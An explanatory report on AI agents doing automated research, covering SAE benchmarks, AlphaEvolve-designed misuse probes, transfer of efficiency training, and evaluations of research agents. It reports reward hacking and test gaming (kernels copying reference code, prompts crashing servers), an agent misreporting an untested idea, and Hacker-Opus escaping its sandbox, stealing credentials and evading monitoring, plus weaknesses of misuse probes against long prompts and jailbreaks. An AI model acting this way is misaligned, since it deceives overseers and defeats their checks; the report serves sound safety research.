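In March 2026 David Chanin, an interpretability researcher at University College London, left an agent running overnight to improve the SAE itself. The agent needed a score, and real language models don't provide a good one because nobody has a list of their true features to compare with what an SAE finds. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) had addressed this by building artificial activations from 16,384 known features. For realism, some features tend to occur together, and others appear only when a broader feature is present.

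The main score on this benchmark is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of an SAE feature's activity that is correct, with recall $R$, the share of the true feature's occurrences that it catches:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A feature scores 1 if it is active exactly when it should be. The best existing design averaged 0.88. A simple classifier trained with the correct answers reached 0.97, and Chanin hadn't thought an SAE, which trains without them, could do as well.

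Chanin gave Claude Opus 4.6 a file describing the task and told it repeatedly to follow the instructions. In each round the agent chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes on one GPU and wrote a report. Chanin sometimes edited the list of ideas in the file. By morning F1 had reached 0.95, and within another day it was 0.97. A separate score, which measures how closely the directions of the SAE's features match those of the true features, rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin estimates that the highest possible score for an SAE of that size is about 0.87.

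The change that impressed him most came from a 2010 paper on a method called LISTA, which he had never heard of. A standard SAE computes its features in one step. The agent's version then takes the part of the activations that those features fail to rebuild, passes it through the encoder and uses 0.3 of the result as a correction. The older algorithms repeat such corrections many times, but the agent found that one was best. Further tests suggested that more elaborate versions rebuild the activations better but track the true features less well.

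The agent also gave more weight to badly reconstructed examples, a method it took from another paper, where it had been proposed for a different purpose. At least two of the other improvements were already options in Chanin's code, and he had suggested one of them. The agent had the advantage of having read both the SAE research and the older literature, and Chanin thinks an expert in both would have found LISTA an obvious thing to try.

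The agent was less impressive at handling results. In one round, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but the agent confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. Prime Intellect saw the same error in weaker models on the speedrun. The agent also tended to keep building on whatever had worked first, and Chanin had to push it towards different ideas. He compares it to a very fast and extremely smart master's student who needs some guidance.

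None of this showed that the new design helps with real language models. Chanin tried it on them and got mixed results. The LISTA correction seemed to break at the 0.3 setting, and at lower settings he couldn't distinguish an improvement from noise. A fair test of one change needs several random seeds and sparsity levels, and can easily cost more than $1,000 in compute.

Besides money, unreliable tests were a difficulty. Chanin (2026) then examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on real models, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He concluded that researchers should stop using two of the tests. In some settings, both gave lower scores to SAEs that had trained longer. He also trained four variants of one design, each from three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably told the variants apart, and 4 of those measured only how well the SAE rebuilds activations.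 On 9 others, a different variant scored best for each seed.

How well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations is a poor measure of whether it has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes results for several SAE designs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data. Two of the SAEs explained almost the same share of the variation in activations, 0.897 and 0.891, but scored 0.64 and 0.49 for how well their features matched the true ones. An efficiency reward based only on reconstruction quality would rate the two almost equally.

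Cheaper computation would help Chanin reduce random error. If training and testing cost a quarter as much, he could average over four times as many seeds, which would halve that error. It wouldn't fix a test whose score falls as the sparse autoencoder (SAE) gets better. Someone has to work out what a good SAE should do and how to measure it before an agent has anything useful to optimize.

### Climbing noise

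Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that loops like Chanin's optimize a design on the same test that is later used to measure its success. Agents can try far more ideas than people, so he suspects that many of their reported gains are noise. He pointed to a similar loop that Andrej Karpathy had used to improve language-model training, where the last improvement was a change of random seed.

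Simple statistics support the objection. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and each measured score varies randomly around the same true value. The best of the 100 will on average look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. With 2,500 changes, the figure rises to about 3.5. Each winner then becomes the starting point for the next round, so a long series of apparent improvements may contain very few real ones. Testing the final design on new data with new seeds removes most of this bias.

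Chanin agreed that much of this kind of research will consist of optimizing for random noise in the results, and that his own experiment probably included a lot of this. He thought the research would still be worthwhile if 90% of its output were noise, as long as the other 10% contained a real insight or gave a researcher a new idea.

Noise probably doesn't explain the whole rise from 0.88 to 0.97. Another researcher had set several Claude agents to work on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, and they reached 0.989 with a different method, which suggests there was room for improvement. A bigger worry is that both designs may exploit peculiarities of one artificial dataset. Chanin suspected this and planned to build a range of datasets with different properties.

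His argument about the 90% also depends on how much it costs to find the other 10%. A test takes 20 minutes on the artificial benchmark. Confirming one improvement on real models would cost about $10,000, at $1,000 per test and one good idea in ten, however little the agent spent coming up with it. The loop is most useful where a fair test is cheap, or where a person can discard most of the ideas without testing them.

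### AlphaEvolve, from kernels to misuse detectors

Google DeepMind has used the same system to optimize kernels and a safety tool. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes this system, in which two versions of the company's Gemini language model propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores each new version of the program. The system then shows the models some of the best versions and prompts them for further changes. This improves the program without requiring changes to the language models.

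AlphaEvolve made an important matrix-multiplication kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. Judging by these figures, the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%. According to Google DeepMind, optimizing a kernel with the system takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. The time saved may matter more to the engineers involved than the 1% reduction in training time.

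In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes need little extra computation because they read activations that the model has already computed. The best ones were about as accurate as a separate language model checking each request, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Their main weakness was that a probe trained on short prompts could miss a harmful request buried in hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. Training on long prompts fixed this but took 22 times as much computation, so the team looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

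AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe, which scores every token and takes a weighted average. In a long prompt, the harmless tokens can outweigh the harmful ones in that average. After about 2,500 attempts, AlphaEvolve had produced designs that rely on the highest-scoring tokens instead, the same basic idea the researchers had developed themselves.

The table shows results on test data that the search hadn't used. The overall error is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary requests count most. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards.

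| Probe | Overall error | Long attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe (starting point) | 3.53% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 2.53% | 4.8% | 11.3% | 1.7% |
| Researchers' selected design | 2.64% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% |

AlphaEvolve's probe was clearly better than its starting point, and almost as good as the one that cost 22 times as much to train. When the researchers resampled their results to compare it with the probe they had designed, each performed better about half the time. They chose their own design for further experiments, and the study's findings informed the misuse probes Google now runs on Gemini.

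The search score left out jailbreaks and long harmless prompts, and AlphaEvolve's probe did worse than the starting design on both. The researchers' design had nearly the same overall error as AlphaEvolve's but missed fewer jailbreaks, a difference that a team looking only at overall error would not have seen.

Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement in their search came from lucky random seeds, and the gains on the test data were smaller than the search results had suggested. They reduced the noise by scoring each design on several seeds. Conmy, one of the paper's lead authors, later raised the same problem with Chanin.

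The team also found reward hacking. In a related task, they used AlphaEvolve to improve a method for disguising harmful requests to get past the safeguards. The test counted a missing reply as a success, so AlphaEvolve sometimes made the prompts long enough to crash the servers. The team changed the test and reported that such surprises were common.

All this took a lot of human work. The researchers would design a test, run a small search, see which unscored measures had lagged behind, find out why, and then run a larger search. They recommend such systems for safety problems that people can express as one or a few numbers, and warn that building a good test involves a large overhead. In terms of Amdahl's law, the agent took over most of the design work, but supervising it added new work.

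Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the original announcement, lists safety measures for advanced AI models among the system's uses and thanks several of the probe researchers. So a tool built for measurable optimization can do useful safety work. But in both kernel optimization and probe design, the system had a program to change and a score to raise. Its success on both shows that some safety problems have this form, but is little evidence of whether practice on kernels would make an agent better at designing probes.

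### What the case reports leave out

People mostly publish projects that worked. Google DeepMind's update lists AlphaEvolve's most significant results but not the number of failed attempts. Chanin was unusually frank about his failures, but even he left out the ideas that didn't work on the benchmark. The 2024 work involves a less obvious kind of selection. Anthropic says it doesn't invest heavily in infrastructure for a research idea until the idea shows some success. Good engineering and good results would therefore often appear together even if the engineering had contributed little to the results.

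The cases also lack comparison groups. The probe study comes closest, because researchers and AlphaEvolve worked on the same problem and did about equally well. But Kramár and colleagues don't compare the hours of human work or the computing power each approach needed, so the study doesn't show that AlphaEvolve made the project faster. In Chanin's case, nobody gave the same GPU and two days to a human expert or to a program that tries settings at random.

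Even a clear speed-up wouldn't show why the agent was good at the work. Anthropic and Google disclose little about how they train their models, so outsiders can't tell how much practice Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini had on efficiency tasks. Claude may also have reached Chanin's best result because its very broad reading had taught it about a 2010 algorithm, or where to look for it. Separating the two explanations would require comparing a model before and after practice on efficiency tasks, as any test of skill transfer would.

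## Experiments on what training with such rewards carries over

No published experiment trains a model on speed tasks and then tests it on alignment research. Some both train and test a model on speed tasks, while others train it on something else and test it on a wide range of tasks.

### A test that would measure transfer

The cleanest test would start with two copies of one model. Researchers would train one copy with RL on efficiency tasks, such as kernel optimization and speedruns, and give the other the same amount of RL on tasks with no speed target, such as writing programs that only have to pass tests. They would then give both copies two sets of alignment tasks, one that mainly needs engineering and one that mainly needs judgment.

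The second copy matters because almost any RL can make an agent better at using tools, recovering from errors and answering in the required format. Suppose the model completes 40% of the engineering tasks before training, 50% after ordinary programming practice and 52% after speed practice. If we compared the speed-trained model only with the original, we would attribute a 12-point gain to the speed rewards, although ordinary practice would have produced 10 of those points.

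Existing work could supply both sets of tasks. For engineering, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) had agents devise training methods that reduce failures such as deception and flattery, which public benchmarks can measure. For judgment, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers which they preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores, and the benchmark keeps only 92 pairs on which they were strongly confident. Human researchers agree with the resulting labels an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agrees with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

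With 92 pairs, only a large effect would be visible. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{92}}\approx 0.051$$

or about 5 percentage points. If the two copies made independent errors, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 7 points, and they would have to differ by about 14 points to pass the usual test of significance. The whole gap between Fable 5 and the human researchers is 17 points. A modest amount of judgment transfer would therefore need a larger benchmark.

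Nobody appears to have published this two-copy experiment, although a limited search could have missed one.

### Models trained to write kernels

In *Kevin*, Baronio and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 180 tasks from KernelBench, a standard collection of kernel problems. The skill carried over to 100 kernel tasks that the model had not seen. With 16 tries of eight rounds each, the trained model found a correct kernel for 82% of these tasks, compared with 56% before training. Its best kernels ran on average at 1.10 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch code, up from 0.53 times.

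Baronio and colleagues also trained a second copy that got only one attempt at each task, with no chance to revise, so comparing it with Kevin can show what the extra rounds taught. When each model wrote 128 separate kernels per task, the second copy did slightly better, reaching 0.70 times PyTorch's speed against Kevin's 0.65. When each model instead spread its 128 kernels over 16 tries of eight rounds, Kevin reached 1.10 and the second copy 0.85. Kevin could also keep improving beyond the four rounds per task it had trained with.

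The difference suggests that Kevin learned to use error messages and timings. An engineer on a safety project needs the same ability, so this is the most promising sign of skill transfer in the kernel research. But the main tests all involved kernels. Kevin may have learned how to respond to feedback in general, or only what to do when a kernel fails to compile or reads memory too slowly. Asking both copies to repair a faulty data pipeline would help distinguish these explanations.

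Later systems write better kernels, but their published results don't settle whether this skill carries over to alignment research. *CUDA Agent* also reports its main gains on KernelBench. *CUDA-L1* found that standard RL algorithms performed poorly at optimizing speed and used a modified one, which changes how the model learns about kernels. In *daVinci-kernel* (2026), a single language model jointly learns to pick techniques from a library, write kernels with them, and turn successful attempts into new entries. The paper describes this as knowledge transfer, meaning transfer from one kernel task to the next. An entry about memory layout could speed up a researcher's SAE training, but it would not help them choose a control group.

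Narrow training can also damage a model. QwQ-32B always starts its reasoning with "Okay", but after about 40 training steps it began to produce openings such as "Okay Amigos". About 15 steps after such openings became more common, its answers began to include repetitive nonsense. Baronio and colleagues delayed the collapse to around step 100, partly by limiting the size of each update. Tests on unrelated tasks could have shown whether the model was losing other abilities in the meantime.

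### Rewards for better ideas on the speedrun

Kernel training combines coming up with an idea and writing the code for it. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, separated the two. One model, the ideator, proposed changes to a training run in ordinary language, another model wrote the code, and a cluster of GPUs ran the experiment. One task was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun in which every run lasted 25 minutes and the reward was 1 divided by the final loss. The starting code had a loss of 3.255, which gave a reward of 0.307.

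Si and colleagues used this reward to train the ideator, Qwen3-30B. Its average reward rose, but its best ideas did not improve. It settled on a few changes that were easy to implement, its reasoning became shorter, and its proposals became less varied.

An average can rise in this way while the list of ideas becomes less useful. Before training, for example, nine of ten proposals might crash and the other might be excellent. After training, all ten might make the same small improvement. The average would be much higher, but a researcher who can test all ten would prefer the first list.

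Fixing the length of each run avoided a further bias towards quick methods. If an agent learns from attempts as they finish, a method that takes five minutes to test provides 12 scored attempts an hour, while a method that takes an hour provides one. The agent then gets most of its practice with the quick method, even if the slow one works better. Safety experiments that involve training new models are often slow, so an agent with this bias would tend to avoid them.

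This is the closest published test of whether speed rewards improve the choice of experiments. Even on the training task, the choice improved only on average. The result comes from one mid-sized model, and better algorithms might preserve the variety of ideas. Still, if the training doesn't improve the best ideas for speedruns, there is little reason to expect it to improve the best ideas for alignment.

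In the same study, an agent sped up training without any RL. Claude 4.5 Opus proposed changes in repeated rounds, with the results of earlier rounds in its prompt. The recipe it found reached the speedrun's target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 minutes for the starting code. The best human entry at the time took 2.1 minutes.

### Practice on a wider range of machine learning tasks

Agents may gain more from varied practice. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 invent machine learning tasks, each with starting code and a score to improve. Of 1,000 proposed topics, 555 led to tasks that ran properly. GPT-5 then attempted each task many times, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate about 17,000 of the better attempts. Because the training used imitation rather than RL, it shows what models can learn from such experience but doesn't test the effect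 of a reward.

The trained models did better on three benchmarks. On MLGym, a set of machine learning tasks, the combined score rose by 5.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 9.1% for the 8-billion model and 5.9% for the 14-billion model. On MLAgentBench, which uses different code and scoring, the largest model's score rose from 0.13 to 0.42. On AutoResearch, where agents had to improve the training of a small language model within fixed resources, much like a speedrun, the trained agents improved the result by 5%.

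Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test format, since the training tasks used the same interface as MLGym. Cai and colleagues accept this possibility, but they found little overlap in content between the task descriptions. They also argue that the interface can't explain all of the gain, because the models improved on the other two benchmarks too.

Their analysis of failures supports the view that the models learned more than the answer format. The original models mostly failed by making the same kind of ineffective edit until they ran out of attempts. After training, the models escaped these loops and most often failed by submitting an answer in the wrong format, which would be unlikely if they had learned little except the format. Getting out of a loop of useless edits is an engineering skill that safety projects need.

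The size of the gain is less certain. *AI Scientist Via Synthetic Task Scaling*, an earlier version of the paper, reported gains of 9% and 12% on MLGym for the two smaller models. The newer version reports 5.7% and 9.1%, averaged over three runs. Cai and colleagues also repeated the training with a weaker teacher, Qwen3-32B. The 8-billion-parameter model then gained 3% on average, but of its three runs, one improved, one got worse and one hardly changed.

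Cai and colleagues compare their models with untrained ones, so the same number of ordinary programming examples might have worked as well. The results make it plausible that some skill transfers between machine learning tasks. But all three benchmarks provide a score to improve, so they don't test judgment about what to measure.

### What mathematics training does to other abilities

Researchers have studied transfer most thoroughly in models trained on mathematics, where answers are easy to check. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One learned by RL, with a reward for correct final answers, while another imitated a larger model's worked solutions. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent.

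| Test | Before training | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Conversation, instructions and similar (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

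The RL copy improved on every measure, while the imitating copy became much worse at conversation and following instructions. The programming result is the most relevant to engineering, because RL on mathematics alone raised the programming score by 11 points. This suggests that a model can apply something it learns from one kind of checkable problem to another.

Huan and colleagues also calculate a transfer index, the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. The index is about 80% for the RL copy on other reasoning tests. The planning test supplies about 87% of the relative gain on those tests because its starting score was so low, and without that test the index would be roughly 15%. The imitating copy improved just as much on the planning test, so the original model may simply have been failing to answer in the expected form.

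Whether training on mathematics helps or hurts performance on other tasks depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems from the earlier project. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other declined. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not produce gains on every task. A two-copy test of speed training would therefore need to use more than one model family.

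Both studies test models on benchmarks with established scoring methods. The benchmarks cover conversation and planning as well as mathematics, but none tests whether a model can decide which safety experiment is worth running. The results are encouraging about transfer to other scorable tasks but provide no direct evidence about tasks without a score.

### Why the same training can help or hurt

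Cheng and colleagues explain their mixed results with a simple model of reasoning. A language model first selects a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that worked in training more common, including on new problems that resemble the training problems. Let $S$ be the set of strategies that training favours for a new problem, and $V$ the set that actually works on it. In the idealised limit of their theory, the chance that the trained model selects a strategy that works is

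$$P_{\text{after}}(V)=\frac{P_{\text{before}}(S\cap V)}{P_{\text{before}}(S)}$$

An invented example shows what this could mean for speed training. Before training, an agent that gets an unexpected result looks for the slow or faulty step 40% of the time, compares the output with a reference 30% of the time, thinks of a rival explanation 20% of the time and questions the measure 10% of the time. Suppose speed training leaves only the first two strategies, in the same proportion. If a new problem requires comparing the output with a reference, the agent's chance of choosing the right strategy rises from 30% to 30/70, or 43%. If it requires a rival explanation, as the lie-detecting probe did, the chance falls from 20% to zero.

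Real models stay well short of this limit. Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after mathematics training, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with the largest falls on programming benchmarks. But training also brought out strategies that had been rare or absent. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to that question.

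The narrowing can make repeated attempts less useful. In mathematics especially, the trained models usually did better than the originals on a single try but solved fewer of the problems when they had 1,024 tries at each. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, which Qwen had rarely solved before training, its single-try success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 1,024 tries also rose, from 34% to 51%.

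The pattern in mathematics resembles what Si and colleagues saw on the speedrun, where the typical idea improved but the ideas became less varied. This tradeoff is good for routine engineering, where a team wants the first version of its code to work, but worse when researchers want many different hypotheses and can discard most of them. Nobody has shown that training for speed suppresses doubts about the measure, but the theory gives a reason to test for it, and a benchmark of finished code would not detect it.

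### Training research taste directly

Developers who want models with better judgment could reward it directly instead of hoping that it carries over from speed tasks, but they need a record of which choices turned out well. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as that record in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They built about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and rewarded models for predicting from the titles and abstracts which paper in a pair had more citations.

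After this training, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. On papers from 2025, published after the training period, it rose from 71.7% to 83.1%, so the model had learned more than facts about particular papers. Some smaller models started much lower. One with 1.5 billion parameters started at 5.3%, far below chance, because an answer counts only if the model picks the same paper when the order of the two is reversed. It later reached 61.9%, partly by learning to answer consistently.

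OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, about the same as the trained Qwen model. Much of the ability to predict citations may therefore come with general ability.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of good judgment. A paper can attract them because it is right, easy to build on or about a fashionable topic. A safety team may need an experiment that exposes a flaw in a popular method, even though few people may cite the result. Tong and colleagues tested their models on unseen fields and other measures of community approval, but a test on *TASTE* would be more informative about alignment research.

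They then used the citation model as a judge to train a second model to propose ideas. The second model writes several follow-ups to a paper, the judge compares them in pairs, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Other AI judges preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's, but this doesn't show that the ideas work. Si and colleagues point to earlier expert reviews in which ideas from language models often looked convincing but proved ineffective when human researchers carried them out.

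A more direct target is whether an idea succeeds. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes models that read a research goal and two competing ideas, reason about them and predict which is better. When the researchers started with RL alone, the model consistently hacked the reward and left its reasoning incomplete, so they had to train it on examples of scientific argument first.

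Both projects turn one part of judgment into a question with a recorded answer. The same could be done for some safety research, for example by asking a model to predict which of two probes will fail on new data. Doing so is much harder for conceptual questions, such as what evidence would justify trusting a more capable successor, because no past cases show which answers were right. Neither project compares its training with practice on speed tasks, so the results show that developers have an alternative but not how much better it is.

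### When the model learns to cheat

Efficiency training can also teach a model to cheat if the correctness check has gaps. While developing *Kevin*, Baronio and colleagues saw a smaller model copy the reference program and submit it. Their stronger model sometimes rewrote only the easy operations and still used PyTorch for the slow one.

Normalizing rewards in RL can make one such success very influential. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a kernel, of which 15 are honest failures that score 0 and one passes the test by copying the reference. If the algorithm subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, the copy gets a weight of about 3.9 and each honest failure about −0.26, no matter how small the copy's reward was. The update then pushes the model strongly towards copying. This happens most easily on tasks that are too hard for the model to solve honestly.

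A model that copies reference programs wastes its training, but a bigger concern is that it may become less trustworthy in other work. The evidence on this has changed as experiments have grown. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking in programming tasks. The model gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but an internal feature they associate with a toxic persona became more active, which they considered a possible early warning.

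*Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies models that can edit both their programs and the tests, still left open whether reward hacking spreads beyond code. Experiments in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) then found that misaligned behaviour rose clearly as models began to hack their rewards, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack.

Anthropic has tested the effect at a much larger scale. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. They wanted to see what might happen in a real training run if a company did little to prevent cheating.

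The model, which they call Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, tried to get around safety monitoring and gave dangerous advice when a grader appeared to want it. Hacker-Opus made unauthorised attacks in all of the team's simulations of recent real incidents, while the version from before it learned to cheat made none.

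Qi and colleagues found no evidence that Hacker-Opus sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. It behaved well when there was no clear grader, or when behaving badly would not have earned a high reward, so ordinary alignment tests can miss its misbehaviour. The same pattern may explain why OpenAI's main test found nothing, if its questions gave the model no score to pursue, though the two experiments also differed in model, training method and amount of training.

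Qi and colleagues chose the 80 environments because they could be hacked and don't single out speed tasks, so their result concerns badly checked rewards in general. A developer with a sound correctness check could train on kernels without teaching this behaviour, as the honest runs in *Shallow Beliefs* suggest. But it is hard to keep every check sound across a large training run, and Qi and colleagues expect this to get harder as models improve.

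### Remedies for learned cheating

Better checks can keep training from rewarding cheating. Baronio and colleagues gave no reward to any kernel that called PyTorch operations, and switched to a stronger starting model that could solve more tasks honestly. In the speedrun experiments, some proposed changes had let the model see future tokens, which makes predicting them trivial. To prevent this, Si and colleagues locked the test settings and wrote a final check that shows the model one token at a time.

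Inoculation prompting limits the damage when training doesn't prevent all cheating. During training, the prompt presents the exploit as acceptable in that setting. The model still learns to use the exploit, but is less likely to learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained this way had misalignment scores close to those of models that had never cheated.

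The wording of the training prompt seems to matter more than the model's stated beliefs. The same researchers trained another model on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being aligned. The model adopted the belief and defended it in debate, but this did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

If an inoculation prompt permits a model to copy the reference program, the model may remain well behaved elsewhere, but it still hasn't learned to write a faster kernel. Qi and colleagues recommend combining such prompts with deliberate attempts to break the training environments and with monitoring of what models do in them.

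These precautions matter for alignment research because agents often work towards a score there too, such as a probe's error rate or the number of failures a new training method prevents. A model like Hacker-Opus could seem trustworthy in conversation but start cheating once a safety team gave it a measurable goal. The two-copy test should therefore also record how each copy got its score, including whether the copy trained on speed tampers with the test more often than the other.

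## Agents strong at optimization, compared on open-ended research

No one has run the two-copy test yet, so the closest evidence comes from existing agents. If practice on speed tasks taught research judgment, agents that write very fast code should also do well on open-ended questions that have no score. Researchers have tested agents on both kinds of work, but rarely the same agent on both.

### Early results on kernels and speedruns

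In 2024, researchers at METR gave AI agents and human experts the same seven machine learning tasks, including speeding up a kernel and training GPT-2 to answer questions. Their paper, *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues), reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. Every expert and agent had a starting solution, up to six H100 GPUs and a way to check the score. On the kernel task, agents using OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a solution that beat those of all nine experts who tried it.

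Across the seven tasks, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The 32 hours were a total over separate attempts, so the human score was the best of four experts working eight hours each.

The agents did well on short budgets partly because they could try so many things. They submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and although most scored close to zero, a few were excellent. If each try succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent tries succeeds is

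$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With a 5% chance of success per try, 20 tries give a 64% chance of at least one success. But someone has to identify which try succeeded. A timer and a correctness check can do this for 20 kernels, while 20 answers to an open research question would need 20 expert reviews. Wijk and colleagues warn that their tasks are smaller than real research engineering, with clearer goals and quicker feedback.

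Early agents were much less impressive on the NanoGPT speedrun. In the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, Zhao and colleagues gave agents one record's code and, in some versions, a description of the change that had produced the next record, written as pseudocode, ordinary text or a short paper. Even with these descriptions, agents using models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't match the known speed-ups. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agents achieved only 46% of the human time saving with hints. Since the hints already contained the idea, the agents were failing more at engineering than at judgment.

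Agents have since become much better at this kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues cite a May 2026 report by Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human baseline in a large automated search for better NanoGPT training settings. The 2025 failures are therefore weak evidence about current agents' engineering skill.

### Faster training code and the pace of research

Anthropic's training-code test shows the same improvement. Claude's speed-up rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold within a year. Anthropic calls the 52-fold result superhuman, but only for optimizing steps within a clearly defined experiment.

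In July 2026 Anthropic assessed a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and concluded that it was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. The model also fell short of Anthropic's threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research. AI may still have had an effect, and even a gain well below the fourfold one that Anthropic's research staff had reported would be considerable.

Amdahl's law is one of several reasons why a 52-fold gain on one task is compatible with this conclusion. Another is that some of the extra work may do little for research. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic lists this among the jobs that people wouldn't otherwise have done, so the fixes didn't put its research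 four years ahead.

More research output also produces less than proportional progress when something else is scarce. Suppose the rate of progress grows with the square root of research output when computing power is fixed. Four times the output would only double the rate of progress. The square root is invented for illustration, but any limit of this kind would make the company's pace rise less than its staff's productivity.

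Anthropic has also tried to measure part of the judgment that its speed test leaves out. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

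Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers' decisions had room for improvement, so this result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than they do. With 129 moments, the 13-point rise is only about two standard errors if the two results are independent. The decisions also came up while people were investigating a known problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, so they are closer to debugging than to choosing a research question. Still, the result suggests that Claude's judgment about what to try next was improving over the same period as speed.

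### A trial on unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research questions, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, gave it to an agent, and asked people who had written that paper to grade the result as they would a conference submission. Because neither paper was public, the agent couldn't look up the findings. The graders had spent months on the question, so they could judge the answer in detail.

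One question, from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas of language models, meaning their fairly stable patterns of behaviour. The agent had to find out whether researchers can break a persona into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's parameters. This matters for safety because a model's persona can affect how readily it hacks its reward or takes unapproved actions.

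The other question, from the University of Toronto, concerned models that make predictions from tables, such as clinical or financial records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they rely on. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has dropped, but not when the data have changed harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the correct answers for the new data and use some feature of these models that older methods lack.

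Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, rented GPUs and full access to the web. They could run copies of themselves as assistants and have several AI tools review their drafts. Nobody told them which approach to take or what evidence would settle the question.

The agents handled the engineering almost entirely by themselves. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. People had to repair only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran the agents. In a survey before the trial, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

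### Why the original authors rejected the results

The original authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the paper on tables 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They did like that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and that the persona agent got one unexpected result. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

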